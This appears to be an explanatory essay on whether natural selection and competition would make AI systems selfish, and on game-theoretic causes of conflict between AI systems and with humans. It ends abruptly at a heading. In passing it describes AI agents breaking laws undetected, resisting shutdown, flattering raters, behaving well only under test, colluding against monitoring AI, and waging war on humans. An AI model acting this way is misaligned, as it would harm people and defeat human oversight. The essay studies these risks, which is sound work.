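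How the agents in these calculations fare depends on who meets whom, how often, and what they can learn about each other. The agents don't think, and intelligence would matter only if it changed this structure of interactions, which could raise or lower *r*. Intelligent cooperators might raise it by recognising one another and refusing to deal with anyone else, while intelligent defectors might lower it by learning to pass for cooperators. Researchers can't determine from theory alone which effect would be stronger, so they have begun to put populations of AI agents through selection to find out.

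### Altruism and war

Kindness towards one's own group and cruelty towards others may have a common origin. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated early human foragers to see how the two might evolve together. Each simulated person is either altruistic or not, and either "parochial", meaning hostile to other groups, or tolerant. Altruists help their own group at some loss to themselves. Tolerant people benefit from peaceful dealings with tolerant members of other groups. Only people who are both parochial and altruistic go to war, because selfish people will not risk death for their group.

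The population consists of 20 groups with 26 members in each generation. Every generation, each group meets another. The more parochial people there are in either group, the more likely the meeting is to turn hostile. A hostile meeting leads to war with a probability equal to the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters, since evenly matched groups avoid battle. War kills 14% of the fighters on both sides. If one side is defeated, it also loses a fraction of its survivors equal to 2.5 times the difference in fighter shares, so it loses half of them when the gap is 20 percentage points. The winners' children fill the empty places.

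In this model, neither trait could spread alone, because altruists give more than they get back and parochial people forgo the gains from trade. The two traits can spread together because groups with many fighters, who have both traits, tend to defeat groups with few, and the benefits of victory go mostly to other fighters. An individual fighter would still do better by becoming selfish or tolerant.

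The simulated population spends most of its time in one of two conditions. In the warlike condition, about 85% of people are altruistic, about 85% are parochial, and three quarters of meetings between groups are hostile. In the peaceful condition, each trait is down to about 15%, and a quarter of meetings are hostile. The population rarely switches between the two, but a switch can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Most people in the peaceful condition are tolerant and selfish, and they keep the peace because they gain from dealing with outsiders. Peace among AI systems might likewise rest on trade rather than on better ethics, and it would then cover only those with something to trade.

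Choi and Bowles get this result without assuming an unrealistically high rate of war deaths. In the warlike condition, 3.6% of the population die in war each generation, less than a third of an estimate for early humans based on archaeology and studies of foragers. But they acknowledge that nobody has found the genes in question, and that teaching can redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders.

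Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) report in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now find the genetic version implausible. They tested whether the model might instead describe how people's attitudes change within a lifetime or a few generations. If so, exposure to conflict should make people both more altruistic and more parochial, but neither population they studied showed both effects. Among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, people near a violent border were more generous to other Nyangatom than people further inland were, but no more biased against a hostile neighbouring group. Americans favoured their own side slightly more when they saw the conflict with the other side as intense, but they were no more generous.

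Chimpanzees show a similar pattern. *Intergroup conflict* (2022) reports that grooming and sharing food before an encounter strengthen the ties that let them attack another group together. It is still unclear how much war shaped cooperation in humans. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* (2022) mentions shared child-rearing and the demands of foraging as rival explanations. If those explanations are right, cruelty played a smaller part in the evolution of human kindness than the model suggests.

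### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues in his 2023 paper that natural selection will shape AI systems too. Selection can act on anything, with or without DNA, that meets the three conditions the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems plausibly meet all three. Companies and armies want different systems for different jobs, developers build new models from the code, data and methods of old ones, and customers adopt some products and drop others. Generations could also be so short that changes which take a species thousands of years might take AI systems days.

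Hendrycks expects competition to favor selfish AI systems. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its own agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent has all the law-abiding agent's options, plus some illegal ones. Over many decisions it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, an agent deeply involved in a firm's daily work will outlast one that is easy to switch off, even if neither wants to survive.

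He uses "selfish" to mean only that a system behaves in ways that help it spread, often at others' expense. Under this definition, an AI system or even a spreadsheet can be selfish if it does a job more cheaply and leaves a human unemployed. It is therefore much easier to show that selection favours this kind of selfishness than that it favours deceit or aggression. The example of the law-breaking agent supports his conclusion better, but it assumes that the crimes bring in more than the fines and lost customers cost.

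Hendrycks also argues that the mechanisms that made humans cooperative would not protect humans from AI systems. Reciprocity would last only while humans had something to offer. Kin selection would lead AI systems to favour each other, because they resemble each other far more than they resemble people. He notes that humans are much more closely related to cows than to any AI, and would not want AI systems to treat them the way humans treat cows. Group competition would favour all-AI teams once human members began to slow a team down. In the worked example's terms, copies of one program that deal mostly with each other have an *r* close to 1, so they could become excellent cooperators without gaining any reason to be kind to humans.

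Hendrycks sees more promise in deliberate measures. Developers could design better training objectives and build something like a conscience into each system, and regulators or coalitions of cooperative AI systems could restrain the rest. He thinks each measure has flaws and recommends combining them.

### Wild animals and domestic ones

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun took the opposite view in 2019, arguing that AI systems have no evolved drives. On their view, as *The Selfish Machine* reports, people who expect machines to crave dominance are projecting their own nature onto them. This is a good answer to anyone who just assumes that intelligent beings want power. But a system without that craving might still seek power as a means, since money, computers and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. And if Hendrycks is right, AI systems will have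 an evolutionary history.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich wrote *The Selfish Machine* as a reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Breeders let gentle dogs reproduce and often kill aggressive ones, and many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it matters little in biological theory. Boudry and Friederich answer that the difference is crucial for predicting character. The evidence that selection produces selfish creatures comes from the wild, where nobody chooses which animals reproduce, whereas people decide which AI systems to build, sell and withdraw.

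Engineers also make changes on purpose, sometimes start from scratch, and borrow freely from competitors. Evolution in the wild mostly works through small, undirected changes that parents pass on to offspring, so conclusions from it may not apply to AI systems. Deliberate selection could still make AI systems dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

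Competition limits a breeder's choices, so Boudry and Friederich look at how it has affected other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer. Passengers avoid airlines with bad records, and regulators impose standards. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They argue that nuclear power has also become safer over the decades. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses than a reactor and engineers understand its workings less well. But they don't see why either difference would favour power-seeking in particular.

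One weakness of the comparison with airlines is that passengers are on board when the plane crashes, whereas a company that buys a ruthless negotiating agent profits while the people it negotiates with bear the losses. Because buyers select for what is good for them, competition should make AI systems safer for their users more reliably than for everyone else, unless the law makes users pay for the harm their systems cause.

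Breeders are also limited to what they can observe. Darwin wrote, in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". AI trainers can likewise reward only what they see, and Hendrycks warns that their systems may learn to tell people what they want to hear. Boudry and Friederich consider an AI system that hides selfish aims to pass selection, and object that this scenario assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. Their objection counts against the idea that selection alone would produce a scheming AI, but it doesn't rule out flattery, which can spread without any hidden aim because the people who rate the answers like it.

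### When breeding would stop

The comparison with breeding holds only while humans control reproduction. Boudry and Friederich say that AI systems would "go feral" if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money. They agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger, because such systems might come to resist attempts to switch them off.

Control can also weaken gradually. Many biologists consider house cats only partly domesticated because most cats choose their own mates. Similarly, a developer might let its current models design and test their successors, and approve the results without being able to judge them. Or every firm might choose its own agents, knowing that it would go out of business if it chose a gentler one. In both cases a human would still approve each release, but human preferences would have little effect on which traits spread.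 The second case requires only strong enough competition and no new technology, so Hendrycks's prediction seems more likely to come true that way.

Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind evolution would return even if humans lost control of AI. Advanced AI systems could plan their own development, and a superintelligence would have no obvious reason to leave its future to chance. They suggest that deliberate design has been gradually replacing natural selection for centuries, in farming and medicine for example, and that smarter minds would continue the trend.

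### Competition that nobody wants

Planning may not help if every planner is caught in the kind of trap that Alexander describes. For example, scientists who would rather do research spend more and more time on grant applications because their rivals do, yet still get roughly the same share of the money. Alexander fears that such sacrifices will continue until competitors have nothing left to give up. Up to now, employers have needed humans, who need sleep, friends and holidays. AI workers may not need any of these, so firms that still allowed time for them would be at a disadvantage. Alexander's preferred solution is a superintelligence with good values that is powerful enough to end the competition.

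The more a value slows a system's growth, the faster selection removes it. Suppose some AI systems devote 5% of their resources to human welfare and grow 5% less per generation than rivals that devote nothing. The ratio of caring systems to uncaring ones then halves about every 14 generations. If they devote only a millionth, halving takes nearly 700,000 generations. A system that cared very slightly about humans could therefore look after them for a long time, as long as this took only a tiny share of its resources. In an all-out race that overheated the planet, keeping people alive might take far more than a millionth. A patient system could also put growth first and act on its values later. Selection would not work against those values in the meantime, but humans might not survive that long.

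The economist Robin Hanson thinks Alexander is far too gloomy. He argues that competition has governed life on Earth for about four billion years, and that the creatures with brains it produced, including about a hundred billion humans, have on average had lives worth living. They could usually get what they wanted because their wants changed along with their world. Hanson expects further competition to produce descendants who value reproduction directly and in the abstract, and he can accept that. He wouldn't find it terrible if people came to communicate by text and most lost interest in music. He is more afraid of a single AI ruler, because governments without rivals can decay, destroy themselves or stop civilisation from expanding into space, and competition is the only robust remedy he has seen for such decay.

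His claim about the past is hard to check, since nobody knows whether the average fish's life has been worth living. His argument will also reassure only people who are content with successors very different from themselves. Hanson and Alexander largely agree that endless competition would change human values, but they disagree about how bad that would be.

### Calling off the race

AI systems might instead agree to stop competing. Competition that uses up shared resources leaves every competitor worse off, and very capable systems should be able to see this. They might also have ways to make binding commitments that humans lack, such as inspecting each other's code. But no single system could end the competition by restraining itself. A system that designed its successors carefully would lose ground to one that copied itself as fast as it could, so an agreement would have to cover nearly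 all systems and keep out newcomers.

An agreement among AI systems to preserve their values would also have to come early. Selection starts with the first systems that compete, but an agreement has to wait until systems can coordinate well enough to make one. If concern for humans reduces growth per generation by 5%, the ratio of caring to uncaring systems falls to a thousandth of its starting value in about 135 generations. Systems that reached an agreement after ten generations might still have much of what their developers had tried to teach them, but after a thousand they would be preserving whatever values selection had favored. Humans could then do worse than under continued competition, because a few of many rivals might keep some concern for people, whereas the parties to an agreement could drop any concern that most of them did not share.

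## Game theory: which causes of human conflict AI systems could escape

AI systems that wanted to stop competing would need an agreement that all of them accept and none of them breaks. People have often failed to reach such agreements, and political scientists have a fairly exact account of why, so we can ask whether AI systems could avoid each cause of human conflict.

### Why fighting is a puzzle

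War is puzzling even if the people who start it care only about what they can win. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon pointed out that fighting always harms both sides, so both would do better to divide the disputed stakes according to their chances of winning instead.

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each side 10. A can expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from fighting, and B can expect 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0. Both therefore do better than war with any split that gives A between 80 and 100. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. A's probability of winning shifts the range but doesn't change its width, which is the sum of the two sides' costs, here 20. There is therefore always a range if fighting costs anything.

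To explain why two states fought, we therefore need to know what kept them from making a deal, not just that they hated each other or that each hoped to gain from war.

The argument assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the prize. Two princes can't each have half a throne, but Fearon thinks few disputes are like this, because one side can pay the other or they can draw lots. Mafia families, for example, have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Robert Powell (2006) argues that even indivisible prizes are really a problem of commitment. In the example, A and B could hold a lottery that A wins 90% of the time. But if A lost, it would get nothing by accepting the result and could still expect 80 from war, so the lottery fails if A can't bind itself to honour it.

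### Secrets and bluffing

A deal can fail because one side knows something that the other doesn't. Suppose only B knows what war would cost it. The cost may be 10, as before, or only 2, in which case B can expect 8 from fighting and will reject anything less. A can demand 92, which B will accept either way, or 100, which B will accept only if its costs are high. (Strictly, A should ask for a fraction less in each case.) If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B's costs are high, demanding 100 is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 94 on average, which is more than 92. A therefore rationally demands 100, despite the 30% chance of war.

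Asking B about its costs would not help, because B would claim to be ready to fight whether or not it was. In July 1914, Russian officials warned that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. German leaders gave the warnings little weight, since they expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" whatever Russia intended. A threat is more believable when it involves a step that a bluffer would be afraid to take, such as mobilising an army, but such steps can start the war.

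The two sides may also disagree about who would win. If A thinks its chance is 0.9 and B thinks its own chance is 0.5, A wants at least 80 and B at least 40, which together is more than there is to divide. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. But it could not have convinced the Russians without explaining how it planned to win, which would have made winning less likely.

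AI systems might be able to solve this problem. Hammond and colleagues note that an AI system could commit itself to erasing any secret it learns, which a human inspector can't do. Japan could have shown its plans to such a system, which would have told the Russians only the odds. A could also learn from B's silence, because B would prove that its costs were low if it could, so A could infer from silence that they were high.

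Inspection works only for facts that someone can prove, and both sides must trust the inspector. Greater intelligence might not be enough, because a system that is better at detecting bluffs may face one that is better at bluffing. Hammond and colleagues observe that failures to cooperate come from the parties' incentives and not from a lack of ability, so general progress in AI may not remove them.

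### Promises that a stronger party would break

Deals can fail even when neither side has any secrets. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.5 today but will rise to 0.9 before the prize is split. B can expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from fighting now. If B waits, A will be able to get 80 by fighting, so B can hope for at most 20. B therefore does better by attacking now.

A would promise B 45 to prevent a war today, since the remaining 55 is more than the 40 that A can expect from fighting. But once A is stronger, it will have no reason to keep the promise, and B knows this. Fearon stresses that B fights now because of the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an attack. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them can't credibly promise to keep it. A could still avoid the war by paying B in advance or by giving up some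 of its future strength.

A first-strike advantage causes a similar problem. If two sides are equally strong but whoever attacks first has a 70% chance of winning, each can expect 60 from a surprise attack after the costs of war. A stable peace would have to give each side at least 60 out of 100, which is impossible. Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes war by itself, since the powers that fought in 1914 had lived in peace with the same weapons. More often, it narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, which makes other problems more dangerous.

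### Meeting again

People often keep promises that nobody enforces, because they expect to meet again. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. A player who defects gains 2 points at once, by getting 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later round, by getting 1 instead of 3. Defecting therefore gains nothing overall if the players can expect at least one more round on average. If the chance of another round is always *s*, the expected number of further rounds is *s*/(1 − *s*), so cooperation can last if *s* is at least 0.5.

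Tit-for-tat punishes less severely, so it requires a higher chance of another round to sustain cooperation. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against tit-for-tat gets 5 and 0 in turn, which beats constant cooperation unless that chance is at least two thirds. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because constant defection by both players remains an equilibrium however high the chance is.

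AI agents that deal with each other thousands of times a day could easily meet this condition. But an agent that cheats could disappear and return under a new name. Hammond and colleagues suggest permanent identifiers for AI agents, so that a bad reputation would follow them. Repetition doesn't help if losing once is fatal. Fearon's example is two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would each most prefer to shoot the other in the back. Neither can rely on punishing the other next time, because the victim would be dead.

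### Merging goals

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on decision theory, thinks AI systems could cooperate much more easily than humans. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) describes one way they could do this, which is to merge into a single agent by combining their utility functions. A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number that represents how much an agent wants it.

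Merging could solve the problem of the rising power. A and B could jointly build a successor today that would spend 55% of the prize on A's goals and 45% on B's, then hand everything over to it. A would then not be around to grow stronger and break the promise. They would have to specify the shares carefully, because a successor that maximised 0.55 times A's utility plus 0.45 times B's might spend the whole prize on A's goals, where each unit would count for more.

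Dai sees two drawbacks for humans if AI systems can merge. First, such systems would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans could not count on those laws surviving. Hanson had hoped that people could live comfortably among far more capable machines if the same laws protected everyone's property. Second, a system that lets humans shut it down or change it might be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would put safer systems at a competitive disadvantage.

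Today's language models have no explicit utility functions to combine. If a model has goals, they depend on billions of numbers and perhaps on its instructions, and nobody knows how to extract those goals and average them with another model's. Two systems could instead train a successor to follow a compromise. But each would have to check that the successor had the agreed values and that the other system hadn't secretly added a bias, and current training methods are not reliable enough for that.

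Merging could stop the two sides from breaking a compromise, but they would still have to agree on one. In the example, both sides would prefer any share for B between 40% and 60% to war, and each would have reason to exaggerate its strength to get a larger share.

### Programs that read each other

AI systems might also make deals by inspecting each other's code, without merging. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea of *program equilibrium* in 2004. Each player in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma submits a program to play for them, and each program can read the other before it moves. Consider a program with just two instructions:

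- If the other program's text is identical to this one, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, even in a single round between completely selfish players.

This program is fragile, because one extra space in the text would make it defect. More flexible programs could try to prove how the other program will behave. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so reading each other's code does not ensure cooperation.

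The larger difficulty is that a neural network is harder to read than a contract, which states in words what each party must do. A language model consists mostly of numbers, with no line that corresponds to "cooperate if the other side does". Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this kind of mutual transparency had yet to find practical applications. They suggest that systems could instead simulate each other before making a deal. But a system that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests. Its owner might also show one model and use another, though cryptography can in principle prove which model produced an answer.

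AI agents could avoid much of this by putting their promises into a short, ordinary program that controls the money. They would then only have to understand that program, not each other. Researchers have tested contracts and mediators of this general kind with AI agents.

### Copies that think alike

Identical copies might cooperate without inspecting each other. A system that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own copy could reason that the copy will almost certainly make the same choice, so they will get 3 each if it cooperates and 1 each if it defects. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning *superrationality*. The copies don't have to be perfect. If the other player makes the same choice with probability *m*, the average payoff is 3*m* for cooperating and *m* + 5(1 − *m*) for defecting, so cooperating is better when *m* exceeds 5/7, or about 71%.

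Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Critics argue that one player's choice does not cause the other's, and that defecting gives a better outcome whichever choice the copy makes. AI systems would benefit from superrationality only if they accepted it, and only against opponents that really were similar to them.

Copies can also have opposed interests. The two agents that hoarded a drug for different hospitals could be copies of one model with different instructions. Superrationality might help them because their situations are symmetrical. But if one copy is buying a house from the other, they can't settle on a price just by making "the same choice". Thinking alike can even prevent a deal, as when two copies each insist on 70% of a prize.

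### Racing to commit

Suppose AI systems overcame these difficulties and could make any commitment binding. In the original example, both sides prefer any split that gives A between 80 and 100 to war, which leaves 20 for them to argue over. If B first commits to fighting if it is offered less than 19, A's best response is to accept 81. If A first commits to demanding 99, B's best response is to accept 1. Both sides therefore want to commit first. If each makes its commitment before it learns what the other has done, they have claimed 118 out of 100 and must go to war, from which A can expect only 80 and B nothing.

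Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, compares these races to the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has done the same. Kokotajlo worries that agents who choose purely by expected consequences would threaten anyone who seemed likely to give in, and would themselves give in to credible threats. They would also have reason to commit early, before they had thought carefully or learned much about each other. He imagines two advanced AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies severely, but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. When they meet years later, they become locked in all-out war.

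One objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that people can't easily commit to carrying out a threat regardless of the consequences, whereas an AI system might only have to change its code. He doesn't say disaster is the default outcome, and he isn't certain the problem is big.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligence could resist such pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within four days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw, but still claimed that the proposal could stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

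Humans have made dangerous commitments of this kind too. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if an attack disabled its leaders. Because people would have had little chance to stop a launch, the threat was more credible, but a false alarm would also have been more dangerous. Hammond and colleagues also warn that credible promises can help criminals. Victims of ransomware, for instance, have more reason to pay a hacker who can guarantee the return of their data.

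### Conditional commitments

AI systems might avoid a race by committing to a procedure instead of a fixed demand. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (Anthony DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes two AI agents, Alice and Bob, that negotiate in two phases. In the preparatory phase, each can commit to a program that sets its rules for the negotiation, check the other's commitments or refuse to check, and spend time thinking or developing better tools. Bargaining begins once each knows which program the other has committed to. The programs exchange demands, and if these are incompatible, each agent does what its program prescribes, such as walking away or fighting. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's will give in, and otherwise accept no less than half.

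DiGiovanni drops game theorists' usual assumption that agents reach an equilibrium, in which each agent's program is a best response to the other's. Alice may have to commit before it knows what Bob will do, and it may guess wrong. Suppose Alice commits to taking at least 50% and Bob to at least 70%, each expecting the other to be flexible. If a fight would leave both with less than they could have had by giving in, this is not an equilibrium, because either could have done better by asking for less. In DiGiovanni's model, even very capable agents can end up in this situation.

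The model leaves out private information, reputations and human developers' decisions. Reputations and careful training might prevent some clashes, while private information could cause more. The model also includes no probabilities, so it shows how bargaining could fail but not how often it would.

One of the tools he lists is a clause that reopens negotiations if the original demands clash. In the race between A and B, a clause that replaced war with a split of 90 and 10 would make both better off. If the clause were too generous, though, each side could make extreme demands with little risk. Both sides would also need clauses that led to the same split.

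### Many fair splits

Agreeing on a split is harder when there are several reasonable ideas of fairness. Suppose two AI systems can share 100 units of computing power if they agree, and get nothing if they don't. One can use all 100 units, but the other has no use for more than 50. The *Nash bargaining solution* maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives them 50 each. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, which means about 67 for the first system and 33 for the second. Both rules follow from plausible principles, but if the first system insists on 67 and the second on 50, they will get nothing.

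In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges argues that aligned and even superintelligent systems could fail to avoid conflict. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, both governments would have seen nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, but they came close to starting one. He thinks superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev might not have avoided it either. Two sides may have different standards of fairness, or start with different beliefs about whether a threat is a bluff. More intelligence might not resolve these differences, because no standard or starting belief is uniquely rational.

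The systems could try to agree on a standard before negotiating, but each standard favours one side, so they would have to bargain over the standard too. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". He expects these problems to be worst between systems that different developers have trained separately. Humans with different upbringings also seem to learn different standards. In experiments with the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Average offers were usually between 42% and 48% among Western university students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies.

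Torges shows that intelligence and good aims don't guarantee agreement, but not that agreement is unlikely. He accepts that if one side can commit first and the other can see it, the second will normally do best to go along. The danger is greatest when both sides commit at the same time, can't change their minds and face a terrible outcome if they disagree. Most negotiations are not like that. For example, if two systems fail to agree on the price of computing power, the result may only be a delay. Systems trained on similar human writing might also have similar ideas of fairness, which could make agreement easier.

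Torges thinks human developers can prevent these clashes more easily than their future systems could. The developers don't yet know which standard would favour them, so they have less to argue about. They could agree to train their systems to bargain in compatible ways, or build one system together. In a close race, though, they might choose incompatible designs before they could agree.

### Conflict between humans and AI systems

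Some of these problems might be worse between humans and AI systems than among AI systems. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's ideas to AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals, that can plan strategically, and that are about as powerful as humanity. He leaves out vastly more powerful systems because they would have as little need to bargain with humans as humans have to bargain with ants.

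Humans and AI systems could easily disagree about who would win a war. They have never fought one, nobody can convert a score on an AI test into a chance of victory, and biological weapons may be useless against software. Some humans might also refuse to believe that an AI system could be a serious opponent, and so see no reason to bargain.

Goldstein's strongest argument concerns shifts in power. AI systems tend to improve with more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and increasingly help to develop their successors. Humanity could therefore be in B's position in the example, with a 50% chance of winning today and a 10% chance later. It might attack before its chances fell, or the AI systems might expect this and attack first. A slow shift is less dangerous because humans might lose less by waiting a little longer than by going to war. Goldstein therefore suggests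 limiting how fast AI systems improve.

Some possible compromises would themselves change the balance of power. Accepting an off switch would weaken AI systems in every later negotiation, while allowing them to improve themselves would weaken humans. The side that gained power could not easily reassure the other with a promise, because it would also gain the ability to break its word.

A war might also be harder to limit once it began. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities and civilians because each side has its own to lose. AI systems might have neither, in which case humans could not offer equivalent restraint in return or retaliate in kind, as tit-for-tat requires. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, as well as property rights and a role in democratic institutions, so that they would have more to lose from war.

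Goldstein's analysis treats AI systems as one side, but today they work for many different people and companies, on computers that humans control. He replies that even loosely organised groups can fight civil wars. His proposal to slow AI progress also depends on an agreement between rival states, which have commitment problems of their own. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that such problems could lead one state to attack a rival before the rival develops superintelligence.

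Wars between AI systems could also harm humans. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Jesse Clifton distinguishes conflict that harms humans from conflict that harms the AI systems involved. Two systems fighting over data centres might not count ruined farmland as a loss. That would narrow the range of settlements that both prefer to fighting, so a small mistake could start a war in which most of the victims were human.

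### What better tools would and wouldn't solve

Prediction, verification and commitment solve different problems.

| Cause of failure | What could remove it | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Different conventions | Communication and better prediction | Decisions that leave no time to communicate |
| Secret strengths or costs | Verification | Facts that nobody can prove |
| Shifts in power and first strikes | Binding commitments | Parties too powerful for anyone to bind |
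| Social dilemmas | Binding commitments, or repeated meetings | Newcomers outside the agreement |
| Incompatible demands | Shared bargaining rules, agreed early | Disagreement over which rules to use |

More intelligence helps most when everyone wants the same result. Hammond and colleagues call a failure between agents with the same goal *miscoordination*, as with their two driving models. They expect it to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting each other.

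Hammond and colleagues use *conflict* to mean failures between agents who have different goals but could all have done better, such as wars, overfishing and failed negotiations. Verification and commitment could prevent many human wars, including those caused by shifts in power. But commitment could also lead agents to make incompatible demands more often, and no tool can give both sides the larger share. Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict could get worse as AI systems become more capable.

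The same tools that prevent conflict also make collusion easier. Sellers like the German petrol stations could more easily trust each other not to undercut if they could inspect each other's pricing programs. Collusion could also weaken safety measures, since some developers use one AI system to check the work of another, which only works if the two systems don't cooperate against the people who rely on them.

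## What the human record shows about intelligence, kindness and cooperation

Players who expect to meet again can cooperate without contracts or inspectors, but they can also defect forever. If intelligence makes agents more cooperative, smarter people should get stuck defecting less often. Experimenters can test that and, separately, whether people who know more about ethics behave better.

### Smarter players in repeated games

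In *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (2008), the economist Garett Jones gathered 36 experiments, dating from 1959 to 2003, in which students at various universities played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, the American college admissions test. Jones suggests that more intelligent groups are more patient and perceptive. But he compared whole universities, which also differ in wealth and in how well their students know each other.

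Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) avoided much of this problem in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* by recruiting at a single British university. Students took an intelligence test, then returned two days later and played for 45 minutes against others with similar scores. The researchers did not tell the students how the groups were formed, and almost nobody guessed. In each round, two players who cooperated got 48 points each, and two who defected got 25 each. If only one defected, that player got 50 and the other got 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner, and when a game ended everyone moved to a new partner.

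High and low scorers began by cooperating at about the same rate. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% among the high scorers but stayed at about 40% among the low scorers.

The high scorers do not seem to have been nicer people. They were no more likely to cooperate in the first round, or to say afterwards that they cooperated because it was right. The difference came largely from low scorers being more likely to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated. Defecting gained them 2 points immediately, but if the partner then defected for the rest of the game, they lost 23 points in each later round, and they could expect three more rounds on average. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. High scorers were, if anything, quicker to punish a defector. In two other games, where breaking a good arrangement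 brought no immediate gain, the groups did about equally well. Grouping students by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, made only a temporary difference to cooperation.

When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. Cooperating could still have earned players more points, since a player who defected stood to gain 2 points in that round and lose 23 in the one further round they could expect on average. Intelligent players therefore don't always find the better equilibrium.

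In a game that players know they will play only once, the effect may even reverse. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* (2013) reports such a result and proposes that intelligent people more easily grasp what is unnatural about the experiment, such as its anonymity, and so see that defecting is safe. But Proto and colleagues describe a one-off experiment by Burks and others in which one player could send money to a second, who could send some back. Players with high intelligence scores sent more as first players. As second players, they returned more to generous partners and less to stingy ones. These experiments suggest that intelligence makes people better at cooperating when it benefits them and more selective about whom they cooperate with. That supports the cooperation claim but gives little support to the inclusion claim.

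### Ethics professors

Ethics professors spend their working lives thinking about right and wrong. If moral knowledge reliably moved people, they should behave at least a little better than their colleagues. In *The Behavior of Ethicists* (2014), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust review 18 measures of whether they do, all from their own research. These are some of the results for American professors:

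| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think regularly eating the meat of mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Say they gave at least 3% of their income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Say they gave blood that year or the year before, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Answered an email that seemed to come from a student | 62% | 59% | 58% |

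Ethicists and other philosophers showed no statistically significant difference on 15 of the 18 measures. Ethicists looked worse on one, because obscure ethics books were about one and a half times as likely as other philosophy books to be missing from libraries. The two measures of charity conflicted. Ethicists reported giving more than other philosophers did, but when the researchers offered to donate $10 for each completed survey, only the other philosophers became noticeably more likely to reply. When Schwitzgebel and Rust combined 17 of the measures with equal weight, ethicists fell short of the moral standard 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%.

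The professors' opinions differed much more than their conduct. Ethicists were about three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating mammals, but only slightly less likely to have recently eaten their meat. Studying ethics may still have an effect, since people who choose the subject might have behaved worse without it. Several of the measures also rely on self-reports.

*The moral behavior of ethics professors* (Hou, Ding and Yu, 2022) repeated the survey in mainland China and found no significant difference between ethicists and other professors on most issues. This is weak evidence, because only 8% of the professors contacted replied, and ethicists were about three times as likely to reply as the others. Schönegger and Wagner had earlier run the survey in German-speaking countries, where about 30% replied, and also found that ethicists behaved no better overall.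 In both replications, meat was an exception, as ethicists held stricter views about eating it and reported behaviour consistent with those views.

### Psychopathy

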